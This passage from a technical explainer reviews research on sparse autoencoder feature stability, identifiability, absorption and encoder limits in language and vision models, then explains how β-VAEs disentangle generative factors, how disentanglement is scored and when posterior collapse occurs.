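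Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in each SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to describe, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses easily described features that another run would find.

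Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective's many local optima. They also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that these differences matter in practice, because the same change to a concept alters the activation differently depending on which run supplied the features.

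Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 percent of the other runs. The table compares SAE types with similar numbers of active features. Stable features reappear in at least 95 percent of other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5 percent.

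| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Top-K | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs are more stable but reconstruct activations less accurately. Training Top-K SAEs for longer makes their features more stable, but about 8 percent were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

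Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features contribute little. They removed stable features from the reconstruction in one test and four times as many unstable features in another, to make up for their lower activity. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features were mostly about spelling, capital letters and punctuation, while those of stable features were more often about phrases and meanings.

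Their explanation is that some concepts share a subspace with fewer dimensions than there are concepts. Different sets of atoms can then describe the subspace about equally well, and the seed determines which set an SAE learns. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 directions reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that shared subspaces can cause the instability, though not that they cause all of it in real models.

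The result is reassuring for GPT-2, but the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and the test compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, so the stability of SAEs with millions of features is still doubtful. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations almost as well as before, but the method requires many training runs.

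### A stable dictionary can still give unstable codes

Two encoders can use the same atoms but give the same activation different codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proved that with some dictionaries, for every encoder there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms for some inputs. The running example has a similar ambiguity, because the codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) rebuild the same activation from the same three atoms.

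To rule this out, they require the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of codes:

(1 − δ)|a|² ≤ |Da|² ≤ (1 + δ)|a|²

Classical theory requires this condition for every combination of k atoms, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations made by pooling the active atoms of two observed inputs. They prove that the atoms and codes are then nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low and the combinations are varied enough. In the running example, pooling a striped red input with a round one gives all three atoms. The code (1, 1, 1) has squared length 3 but reconstructs the zero vector, so δ would have to be 1, a value at which the condition gives no guarantee.

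Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to a Top-K SAE. They allowed negative coefficients, penalised overlap among atoms likely to be active together, and gave the encoder five steps to refine its code. The table shows the agreement between runs. The score for atoms is their average cosine similarity, and the score for codes is the number of active features two codes share, divided by the number active in either.

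| Version | Synthetic data: atoms | Synthetic data: codes | Pythia-160M: atoms | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The full method was nearly perfect on synthetic data but no better than plain Top-K on Pythia. On the image model DINOv2, it was less consistent than Top-K, and the version without the five-step encoder did best (0.59 for codes, against 0.52 for Top-K). The five-step encoder reconstructed real activations most accurately, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is training rather than what the encoder can express.

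On Pythia, the whole improvement came from negative coefficients. The argument for allowing them is that ordinary SAEs often use two atoms for opposite directions. But allowing them also assumes that opposite directions belong to the same concept. In the running example, a sparse code with negative coefficients would describe a striped red input as "minus round".

### Merged, split and absorbed features

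Sparseness can favour the wrong atoms even when training works perfectly. In the earlier example where all striped things were red, a merged atom for "striped and red", (0.5, 0.866), cut the penalty for a striped red input from 2 to 1. When the concepts are perpendicular, their sum has length √2, so the penalty falls only to about 1.41. Top-K does not penalise size, but a merged atom takes up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves room for another atom.

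With only three atoms, the merged atom took the place of the striped one. An SAE with a fourth atom can keep all three original atoms and add the merged one. The striped feature is then active for inputs that are only striped and for striped round ones, but not for striped red ones, which the merged atom describes with one active feature instead of two. This is called absorption, where a general feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with "L" that may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. A researcher who uses the general feature as a detector would unknowingly miss those examples.

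Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs, but thought the available measure might not suit the layers they studied. Some researchers blame absorption on the one-pass encoder. But in the running example, a full search gives the same result, so a better encoder alone would not remove this kind of absorption.

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tracks a golden retriever feature in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The paper's method, which searches for each code instead of using an encoder, learned one golden retriever atom in a dictionary of 3,072 atoms. In a dictionary of 12,288, it learned six related atoms, including ones for fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. ReLU and Top-K SAEs kept almost the same general atom at both sizes, with similarities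 of 0.99 and 0.98.

The finer atoms do not appear to be noise. Choi and colleagues' larger CLIP dictionary had about 9,000 atoms that recurred across seeds, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The retriever atoms were also active on different, partly overlapping sets of images. A model's activations can apparently be described reproducibly at several levels of detail. The researcher's choice of dictionary size and method seems to determine which level appears, so the number of features in an SAE is not the number of concepts in the model.

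For hierarchical concepts, *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes an encoder that selects one atom at a time. On synthetic trees of concepts, this encoder was the only method tested that preserved relations both within and between levels. But a step-by-step encoder can't choose between a general and a specific atom by meaning. Given the four atoms above and a striped red input, it would select the merged atom first, because that atom matches the input exactly.

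### Concepts with the wrong shape

A feature can match a concept only if the encoder can separate the concept's examples from other activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which boundaries each encoder allows. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature depends on one linear score, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary. A Top-K feature is active only when its score is among the K highest, so its region can have a more flexible shape, but it still separates activations mainly by angle.

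In a test with clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept, ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster far from the centre with an F1 score of 1, meaning that a feature was active on every point in the cluster and on no others. For a cluster near the centre, which no straight line could separate from the others, their F1 never exceeded about 0.5.

Top-K had a different problem because it allows every input the same number of features. Hindupur and colleagues made five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, and Top-K explained 80 percent of the variance in a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. Real models contain both kinds of concept. In some language models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, so no single direction represents them.

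Hindupur and colleagues responded with a new encoder, SpaDE, which gives each feature a prototype point wᵢ and computes

a = Sparsemax(−λ|h − wᵢ|²).

Sparsemax turns the scores into non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, with zeros for prototypes that are too far away, so the number of active features can vary from input to input. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both test clusters, and on DINOv2 activations its best features matched image classes more closely than those of the other SAEs. These tests used concepts that exclude each other, which suits a method based on distance. When concepts combine freely, each combination has its own location, and SpaDE might learn a feature for each combination instead of one for each concept.

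Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give an exact condition for when ReLU features can separate a concept from all other inputs. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. A single feature can separate a concept only if the hull of its examples does not touch the hull of the other inputs. A group of features that must all be active together can separate more concepts, but the hull of a concept's examples must still contain none of the other inputs.

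In the running example, the concept "exactly one property present" fails this test. Its three examples form a triangle around (0, 0), the point for the input with no properties. If a group of ReLU features, of any size, are all active on each of the three examples, they are also all active on the empty input. Splitting a concept into more features therefore does not always solve the problem.

### The gap between one pass and a full search

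Even with a good dictionary, the encoder may not return the best code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the difference the amortisation gap and notes that it is zero only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

In the running example, no amount of training can make the encoder give every feature the right coefficient. The striped feature should have the coefficient 1 for inputs that are striped, striped and red, or striped and round. Their activations are three points that don't lie on one line, so a linear score that equals 1 at all three must equal 1 everywhere in the plane, including at the empty input, where the coefficient should be 0. The encoder can switch on the right features in seven of the eight rows, but it can't also give them the right strengths. A search for the non-negative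 code with the smallest coefficients gets both right in those seven rows.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when the atoms barely overlap. They replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, a step-by-step search that picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this with the remainder. For the activation (0.5, 0.866), the first step gives striped a coefficient of 0.5. This leaves (0, 0.866), so the second step gives red a coefficient of 0.75. Two more steps raise the coefficients to 0.875 and 0.94, and further steps bring both closer to 1.

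On images of handwritten digits, this method kept improving as the dictionary grew, while ordinary SAEs levelled off. Its dictionary contained more strongly overlapping atoms, but the atoms it combined for any one image overlapped less.

Choi and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with known atoms. They trained SAEs as usual, froze the dictionaries, and searched for a better code for each input. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect recovery of the true atoms or codes.

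| SAE and number of atoms | Atoms | Codes: one pass | Codes: search | Variance explained: one pass | Variance explained: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 66% | 89% |
| Top-K, 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 81% | 92% |
| Top-K, 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 40% | 42% |

The search helps a great deal when the atoms are right but hardly at all otherwise. Choi and colleagues suspected that poor codes during training also lead to poor atoms, since each dictionary update depends on the current codes. Their method therefore alternates between two steps, as Olshausen and Field's did. It searches for the best non-negative code for every training input under an L1 penalty, then updates the dictionary.

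They needed two additions to make this work. The first refits the active coefficients without the penalty, which would correct the code (0.8, 0.8, 0) in the running example to (1, 1, 0). The second penalises atoms that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the search alone left 9,767 of 12,288 atoms unused and explained 69 percent of the variance. Refitting removed the unused atoms and raised the variance explained to 92 percent, but 3,191 atoms were near-duplicates, which the second addition eliminated.

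The complete method recovered atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real activations from two image models and two language models, it scored 0.84 for atoms and 0.78 for codes on agreement between seeds. These scores are 17.6 and 35.9 percent above the average of six other SAEs, including matching pursuit and a version of Nelson and colleagues' method. They are 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best competitor on each measure, so the main advance is in the codes, where earlier methods were weakest.

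The timing of the search seems to matter. After training, Nelson and colleagues also replaced their encoder with a search that allowed negative coefficients. The agreement between codes rose from 0.49 to 0.91 on synthetic data, but fell from 0.63 to 0.40 on Pythia. Choi and colleagues searched throughout training, so their atoms developed together with the codes. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the teams also used different search algorithms and only Choi and colleagues required non-negative coefficients.

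Training takes more computation when every code has to be searched for. Choi and colleagues studied four models, all with activations of only 768 numbers, and it is still unknown whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

### Comparisons with linear probes

If someone already knows which concept to look for, a linear probe is an alternative to an SAE. An SAE learns without labels, so the concept may be missing from its dictionary or spread over several features. In the running example, a probe for "striped" is right in seven of the eight rows. The striped feature of the four-atom dictionary is right in only six, because it is inactive for striped red inputs. Combining it with the merged feature raises this to seven.

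Sparse probing tests how well a few SAE features capture a concept, by training a classifier on only the features that best distinguish it. Choi and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks on text and scored the classifiers from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Top-K SAEs on Pythia-160M averaged 0.72 with one feature and 0.80 with five, which suggests that single features often capture only part of a concept. Choi and colleagues' own method, which increased agreement between seeds, had similar scores of 0.73 and 0.78.

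*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several 2025 studies in which SAEs generalised poorly across tasks or performed badly in practical applications. One is a case study of sparse probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, who assembled the 113 tasks. These results are unsurprising, because a probe can use the whole activation and is trained directly on the concept. An SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody has labels or knows in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers can then use the SAE to find a candidate concept, and train a probe on new labels to check whether the SAE feature detects it well.

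High scores in sparse probing are also weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues fixed all the atoms of an SAE at random directions and trained only its other parameters. With 225 active features per token, the best single feature had an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as in a fully trained SAE. The dictionary had 73,728 features, and with that many, some will match almost any concept by chance.

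### Readable features from random parts

SAEs can produce readable features even from a network that has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. This is probably because even a random network gives different activations to different words, so a feature can respond to a particular word and have an accurate description. High description scores therefore do not show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

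Stability across seeds was a better test. SAEs trained on the real GPT-2 had many stable features over a wide range of matching thresholds, but most features of the SAEs trained on the random copy were unstable.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the SAE random. In the mildest version, each atom could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones, and their descriptions scored 0.88 instead of 0.90.

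This version is less random than it sounds, because the atoms had plenty of room to learn. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. The stricter versions, with either the atoms or the encoder's directions completely fixed, explained only 58 and 60 percent of the variance and did worse than fully trained SAEs on a test of editing the model's answers. Learning therefore improves reconstruction and editing but barely improves single-feature probing.

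The same team also tested recovery directly, using 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE types explained about 71 percent of the variance. Top-K recovered 43 percent of the directions, and the other three types only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9 percent, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

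This test is hard because k log(m/k), the quantity from the compressed-sensing rule, is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. In the easiest setting of Choi and colleagues, it is about 236, well below the 768 dimensions available, and several ordinary SAEs recovered most of the atoms. Their results worsened with larger dictionaries and less even frequencies. Nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a real language model, so a good reconstruction score cannot establish that an SAE has found the true directions.

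Agreement between seeds is more informative, although it is also indirect. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, it correlated strongly with recovery of the true atoms (r = 0.90) and the true codes (r = 0.99), but the concepts in those experiments occurred independently. When two concepts usually occur together, every run may merge them into the same atom, so the runs would agree without having separated the concepts.

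## Disentangled factors: how β-VAE works

Sparse coding describes data with a few active atoms from a large dictionary. The β-VAE is instead designed to learn a short list of numbers that each follow one generative factor, such as the horizontal position or size of the discs in the earlier example. It does this by adding noise to these numbers and penalising the model for encoding them precisely.

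### The parts of a variational autoencoder

The β-VAE is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE), a type of network that Kingma and Welling introduced. Its encoder does not turn an input x into a single code. For each latent j, it computes a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², both of which depend on x. The network then draws the latent's value at random:

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ

Here εⱼ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The decoder rebuilds the input from the noisy values. The distribution of z for a given input is the posterior, q(z|x). In a standard VAE it is diagonal, meaning the noise in each latent is independent of the noise in the others.

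The remaining part is the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that gives every latent a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Training penalises the difference between posterior and prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one latent this is

KLⱼ = ½ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

A latent with mean 1 and variance 0.25 has a penalty of ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or about 0.82 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The penalty is zero only if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and a latent with these values for every input is pure noise.

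In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treat each latent as a noisy communication channel. The encoder can send more information through it by spreading the means it assigns to different inputs further apart or by reducing the noise, and both raise the KL divergence. Averaged over the data, this divergence is an upper limit on how much information the latents carry about the input.

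### The objective as a limit on capacity

Higgins and colleagues start from a constrained problem. The network should rebuild its inputs as well as possible while the KL cost stays below a limit ε:

maximise E[ln p(x|z)] subject to KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) < ε.

The first expression is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original input, which is high when the reconstruction is good. The standard way to solve such a problem is to subtract the constraint, multiplied by a number β:

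E[ln p(x|z)] − β (KL − ε).

Since β and ε cannot be negative, dropping the term βε gives a lower bound, and this bound is the β-VAE objective:

L = E[ln p(x|z)] − β KL.

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Raising β to 4 increases the penalty for the example latent from 0.82 to 3.27.

The β-VAE paper hypothesizes that a larger β produces disentangled latents because the prior treats the latents as independent and the limit on how much information they carry rewards efficient codes. If independent factors generated the data, the most efficient code might well have a latent for each. The paper supports this hypothesis with experiments but does not prove it.

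### Why unneeded latents switch off

A latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than β times the KL divergence of its posterior from the prior. Otherwise, the loss is lowest when the latent is pure noise, which makes the KL divergence zero. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the posterior then equals the prior.

The threshold is exact for a linear VAE. Suppose the data vary along perpendicular directions, with variance v along one of them, and the decoder assumes Gaussian noise of fixed variance s². *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that the latent for this direction collapses when βs² reaches v. While βs² is below v, the latent's KL divergence averages ½ ln(v/βs²) nats and the squared error along this direction is βs². After the latent collapses, the error is v.

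For the discs, suppose that position accounts for a variance of 16 and size for a variance of 3, with s² = 1.

| β | Position: KL cost (nats) | Position: error | Size: KL cost (nats) | Size: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 4 | 0 (off) | 3 |
| 16 | 0 (off) | 16 | 0 (off) | 3 |

A third latent would be off in every row, because it would have no variance left to explain. The same happens in trained networks. Burgess and colleagues trained models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

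They also tested which factors become worth encoding first. They gave a decoder the true factors of simple white shapes, added adjustable noise to each factor, and slowly raised the total KL allowance from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below about 5 nats, only position was encoded. Size followed at about 6 nats, and then shape and rotation. Position is worth encoding first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels causes a large pixel-by-pixel reconstruction error.

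### Why latents line up with particular axes

Switching off unneeded latents does not disentangle the others. A network could encode the discs as the sum and difference of position and size, and the decoder could undo the mixing. The prior doesn't prevent this, since any rotation leaves a standard normal distribution in several dimensions unchanged. In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) proved that, for every β, rotating the latents also leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged, provided the encoder's noise can rotate with them.

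A diagonal posterior favors some rotations of the latent space over others because its noise has to line up with the latent axes. Burgess and colleagues suggested how this could align latents with factors. Position has to be precise, while size can be noisier. If each has its own latent, the encoder can give each a suitable noise level. If both latents mix position and size, noise in either one blurs the position, so both have to be precise and the KL term increases.

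Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, worked through an example with two latents, x and y, and a decoder with three outputs:

(4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise with variance σₓ² in x adds (16 + 9 + 25)σₓ² = 50σₓ² to the expected squared error, and noise in y adds 3σᵧ². If the limit on the KL divergence fixes the product σₓσᵧ at 1, the total error is lowest when the two contributions are equal, which gives 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the coefficients from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the lowest possible error to 52.4. The rotated code holds the same information and has the same KL divergence, but its noise adds more than twice as much error. The best rotation gives an error of 23.2 and makes the changes that the two latents produce in the output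 perpendicular.

Rolínek and colleagues proved that this holds more generally. In every optimal solution to a simplified version of the objective, changing different latents moves the decoder's output in perpendicular directions around each data point. They also trained β-VAEs without the diagonal restriction on the posterior, using a standard dataset of simple shapes. These models averaged 0.12 on a disentanglement score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for normal β-VAEs and 0.09 for plain autoencoders. This is good evidence that the diagonal posterior, which designers had probably chosen for computational convenience, causes much of the disentanglement.

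The favoured axes may differ from the generative factors. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) that the best linear VAE recovers the principal components of the data, provided their variances differ. These components are perpendicular directions, and they match the factors only if the factors also change the data in perpendicular directions and by different amounts.

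### Scoring disentanglement

To compare models, Higgins and colleagues needed images with known factors. They drew hearts, ovals and squares at 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions, in 6 sizes and 40 rotations. Every combination appears once, which makes 737,280 images. Later papers call this dataset dSprites.

Their metric measures whether a simple classifier can tell from the latents which factor two images share:

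1. Choose one factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate a pair of images with the same size but independently chosen values for everything else.
3. Encode both images, using the means without noise, and take the absolute difference in each latent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a batch of pairs and average the differences.
5. Train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from these averages. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

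If the disc code is disentangled, pairs of discs of equal size have an average difference of zero in the size latent and a clearly larger one in the position latent, so the classifier can easily identify size as the fixed factor. If the latents are instead the sum and the difference of position and size, and both factors vary equally, every batch has the same average difference in both latents, and the classifier can do no better than chance.

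| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

DC-IGN is a semi-supervised network trained with information about which factor varies. InfoGAN is an unsupervised image generator that learns to make some of its random inputs recoverable from its images. ICA stands for independent component analysis. The β-VAE matched DC-IGN without any labels, and it differed from the ordinary VAE only in the value of β.

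The 99.23 percent score describes only the better half of the results. Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had failed to train properly. The classifier also had to distinguish only four factors, because the test left out shape.

The metric can also give a perfect score to a mixed code. In the sum-and-difference code, if position varies more than size, pairs of equal size differ by a large amount in both latents, while pairs at the same position differ by a small amount in both. A linear classifier can then separate the two cases perfectly, even though neither latent follows a single factor. PCA's high score is another reason for caution, since its components don't generally match generative factors.

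Looking at the latents directly gives better evidence. In the β-VAE, two latents followed horizontal and vertical position, one followed size, and two encoded rotation, apparently as a sine and a cosine. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the latents mixed at least two factors. The β-VAE's result is impressive for a model trained without labels, although it split rotation across two latents.

Other measurements on the same dataset showed a smaller advantage or none. Rolínek and colleagues' score averaged 0.33 for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 0.21 for an ordinary VAE, with wide variation between runs. Their score is lower when two latents share a factor, as happens when the latents are rotated. Mathieu and colleagues used another metric and saw no gain from increasing β with the standard prior. Their scores improved when they gave the latents unequal prior variances, which removes the prior's rotational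 symmetry.

Higgins and colleagues also trained β-VAEs on more realistic images and judged the results by changing one latent at a time. On chairs, separate latents controlled viewing angle, width and leg style. On photographs of celebrities, some latents controlled skin colour and image saturation, but another changed an elderly man into a younger woman, mixing age with gender. Nobody has a list of the true factors for these photographs, so they can't be used to calculate a disentanglement score.

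### What the dataset made easy

The shapes dataset contains every combination of its factors, so the factors are exactly independent. Nothing else varies between images. The dataset's designers also chose the steps between values so that neighbouring images differ by as few pixels as possible. When Higgins and colleagues removed intermediate positions, sizes and rotations, the scores fell. The smaller number of images was not the main cause of the drop, because a subset with about 55 percent of the images still worked if it kept the small steps.

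Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, found a less visible advantage. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the most and the least disentangled. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image that improved reconstructions from the least disentangled model's code and worsened those from the most disentangled model's code. The pattern left the factors unchanged. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images.

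The table shows their results for the shapes dataset and for Shapes3D, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes. The score is the mutual information gap. For each factor, this is the difference between how much information the most informative latent and the second most informative latent carry about the factor, divided by the total information in the factor. PCL is a non-VAE method that separates factors using the order of images in time.

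| Model and dataset | Original images | Added pattern | Random noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, shapes | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| β-VAE, Shapes3D | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| PCL, shapes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| PCL, Shapes3D | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the pattern removed most of the β-VAE's disentanglement, while random noise did not reduce it. On the simpler shapes, noise alone accounted for more than half of the drop in disentanglement. PCL was unaffected, so the patterns had not hidden the factors. The patterns had changed only the local directions of variance, which a nonlinear VAE aligns with much as a linear VAE aligns with principal components.

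The local structure of the images may also explain why latents line up with horizontal and vertical position. The two matter about equally for reconstruction, so their overall variance gives no reason to prefer these axes to diagonal ones. Zietlow and colleagues designed their patterns to cause failure, so the experiment does not show that natural images are equally unfavourable. They leave open whether real data have the helpful structure.

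### The price of a large β

The disc table shows two drawbacks of increasing β. The error in every encoded factor grows, and the model stops encoding factors that have little effect on the pixels. Higgins and colleagues saw both in their image models, as blurred reconstructions and lost details. They also found that the disentanglement score follows an inverted U as β increases. The score is low at small β because the latents have room for a mixed code, and it falls again at large β because there is not enough capacity for all the factors and the remaining latents have to combine several. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) analyses a simple model with independent factors and also finds that an intermediate β is best for inferring them.

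The best β differs widely between datasets. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for the simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. Part of the reason is that, with a Gaussian decoder, the effect of β depends on the decoder's noise variance. Lucas and colleagues point out that changing one has the same effect on training as changing the other, apart from the learning rate. In the disc table, only the product βs² matters, so β = 4 with s² = 1 gives the same code as β = 1 with s² = 4.

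Someone with labels for a few factors can use the disentanglement metric to choose β. When there are no labels, Higgins and colleagues recommend changing each latent and inspecting the resulting images, which brings human judgement into a method that otherwise needs none. Reconstruction quality doesn't help in choosing β, because the sharpest reconstructions often come from codes that mix factors together.

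Burgess and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by letting capacity grow during training. Their version penalises the distance between the KL divergence and a target C, and raises C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. The network can encode position first and add other factors later without disturbing that encoding. On coloured shapes, the latents separated position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions looked almost like the originals. Other successors to β-VAE add a separate penalty for dependence between latents. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) lists FactorVAE and DIP-VAE among them.

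Settings that suit images may fail on other data. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) varied each latent over its usual range and measured the average change in the decoder's output. For β-VAEs, the change was 0.133 on images but 0.043 on tables of mixed numerical and categorical data. Models whose latents had less effect also reconstructed their data worse (r = −0.886). Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but the columns of a table often don't, so the same β can remove more useful information from a table.

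### Complete collapse above β = 1

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) proved that for every β above 1, training a certain kind of β-VAE drives the information its latents carry about the factors to zero, which seems to rule out any useful β.

The proof is for a linear model with Gaussian factors and noise. The encoder multiplies the data by a matrix B and adds noise with covariance Σ. The decoder multiplies the latents by another matrix and adds noise of its own, whose full covariance it also learns. At an optimum, these four quantities must satisfy four equations. Applying the equations repeatedly, as an update rule, gives after n steps

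Bₜ₊ₙ = β⁻ⁿ Σₜ₊ₙ Σₜ⁻¹ Bₜ.

The encoder's noise variance never exceeds the prior's variance of 1, so Σ cannot offset the shrinking factor β⁻ⁿ. With β = 2, this factor is below 1/1000 after ten steps. B therefore shrinks to zero, and the latents no longer depend on the data.

A single direction with variance v shows why the learned decoder noise matters. While its latent is on, the loss is

½ ln s² + β/2 + (β/2) ln(v/βs²),

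apart from a constant. The first term comes from the Gaussian formula and penalises a noisy decoder, the second is the reconstruction error, and the third is the KL penalty. Increasing ln s² by 1 raises the first term by ½ and lowers the third by β/2. If β is above 1, more decoder noise always reduces the loss, until the latent switches off and the decoder treats all the variation as noise.

This argument depends on the decoder having a separate noise level for every direction, which a full covariance allows. Suppose instead that all pixels share one learned noise level, and that two latents can fully describe images of 100 pixels. Increasing ln s² by 1 now adds 50 to the loss (½ for each pixel) and subtracts β (β/2 for each latent). The latents stay in use as long as β is below 50. This agrees with *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, where the limit is the number of data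 dimensions divided by the number of latents the data can fill. The limit is lower if the latents leave some variation unexplained. If the decoder noise is fixed, the threshold is the earlier one, βs² = v, and β = 1 is not special.

Vu and colleagues' experiments show the same difference. In linear simulations with 100-dimensional data, ten latents and five factors, the scores collapsed abruptly once β passed 1. They also trained image models with 15 latents on Shapes3D, the shapes dataset and a set of real photographs, with β from 1 to 256. The scores for these models peaked at intermediate values of β and declined gradually. The image models had a Bernoulli decoder, which predicts a probability for each pixel and has no separate noise level to learn. Higgins and colleagues' model of the simple shapes had the same kind of decoder, so the theorem doesn't contradict the success of β = 4.

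Image models do lose information when β is large enough, but the fixed-noise threshold is a better guide to when this happens. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that an ordinary VAE collapses completely when its decoder variance exceeds the data's variance in every direction. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) shows that, for a minimal VAE, collapse is inevitable beyond a certain β, however large the dataset.

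As a remedy, Vu and colleagues add a second reconstruction penalty, λ times the squared error. In their image experiments, this improved both reconstructions and disentanglement scores at high β. But for a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise variance s², adding the penalty is equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2λs². With s² = 1 and λ = 4, for example, β = 32 becomes about 3.6. A smaller β might therefore have achieved some of the same improvement.

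### What the method assumes

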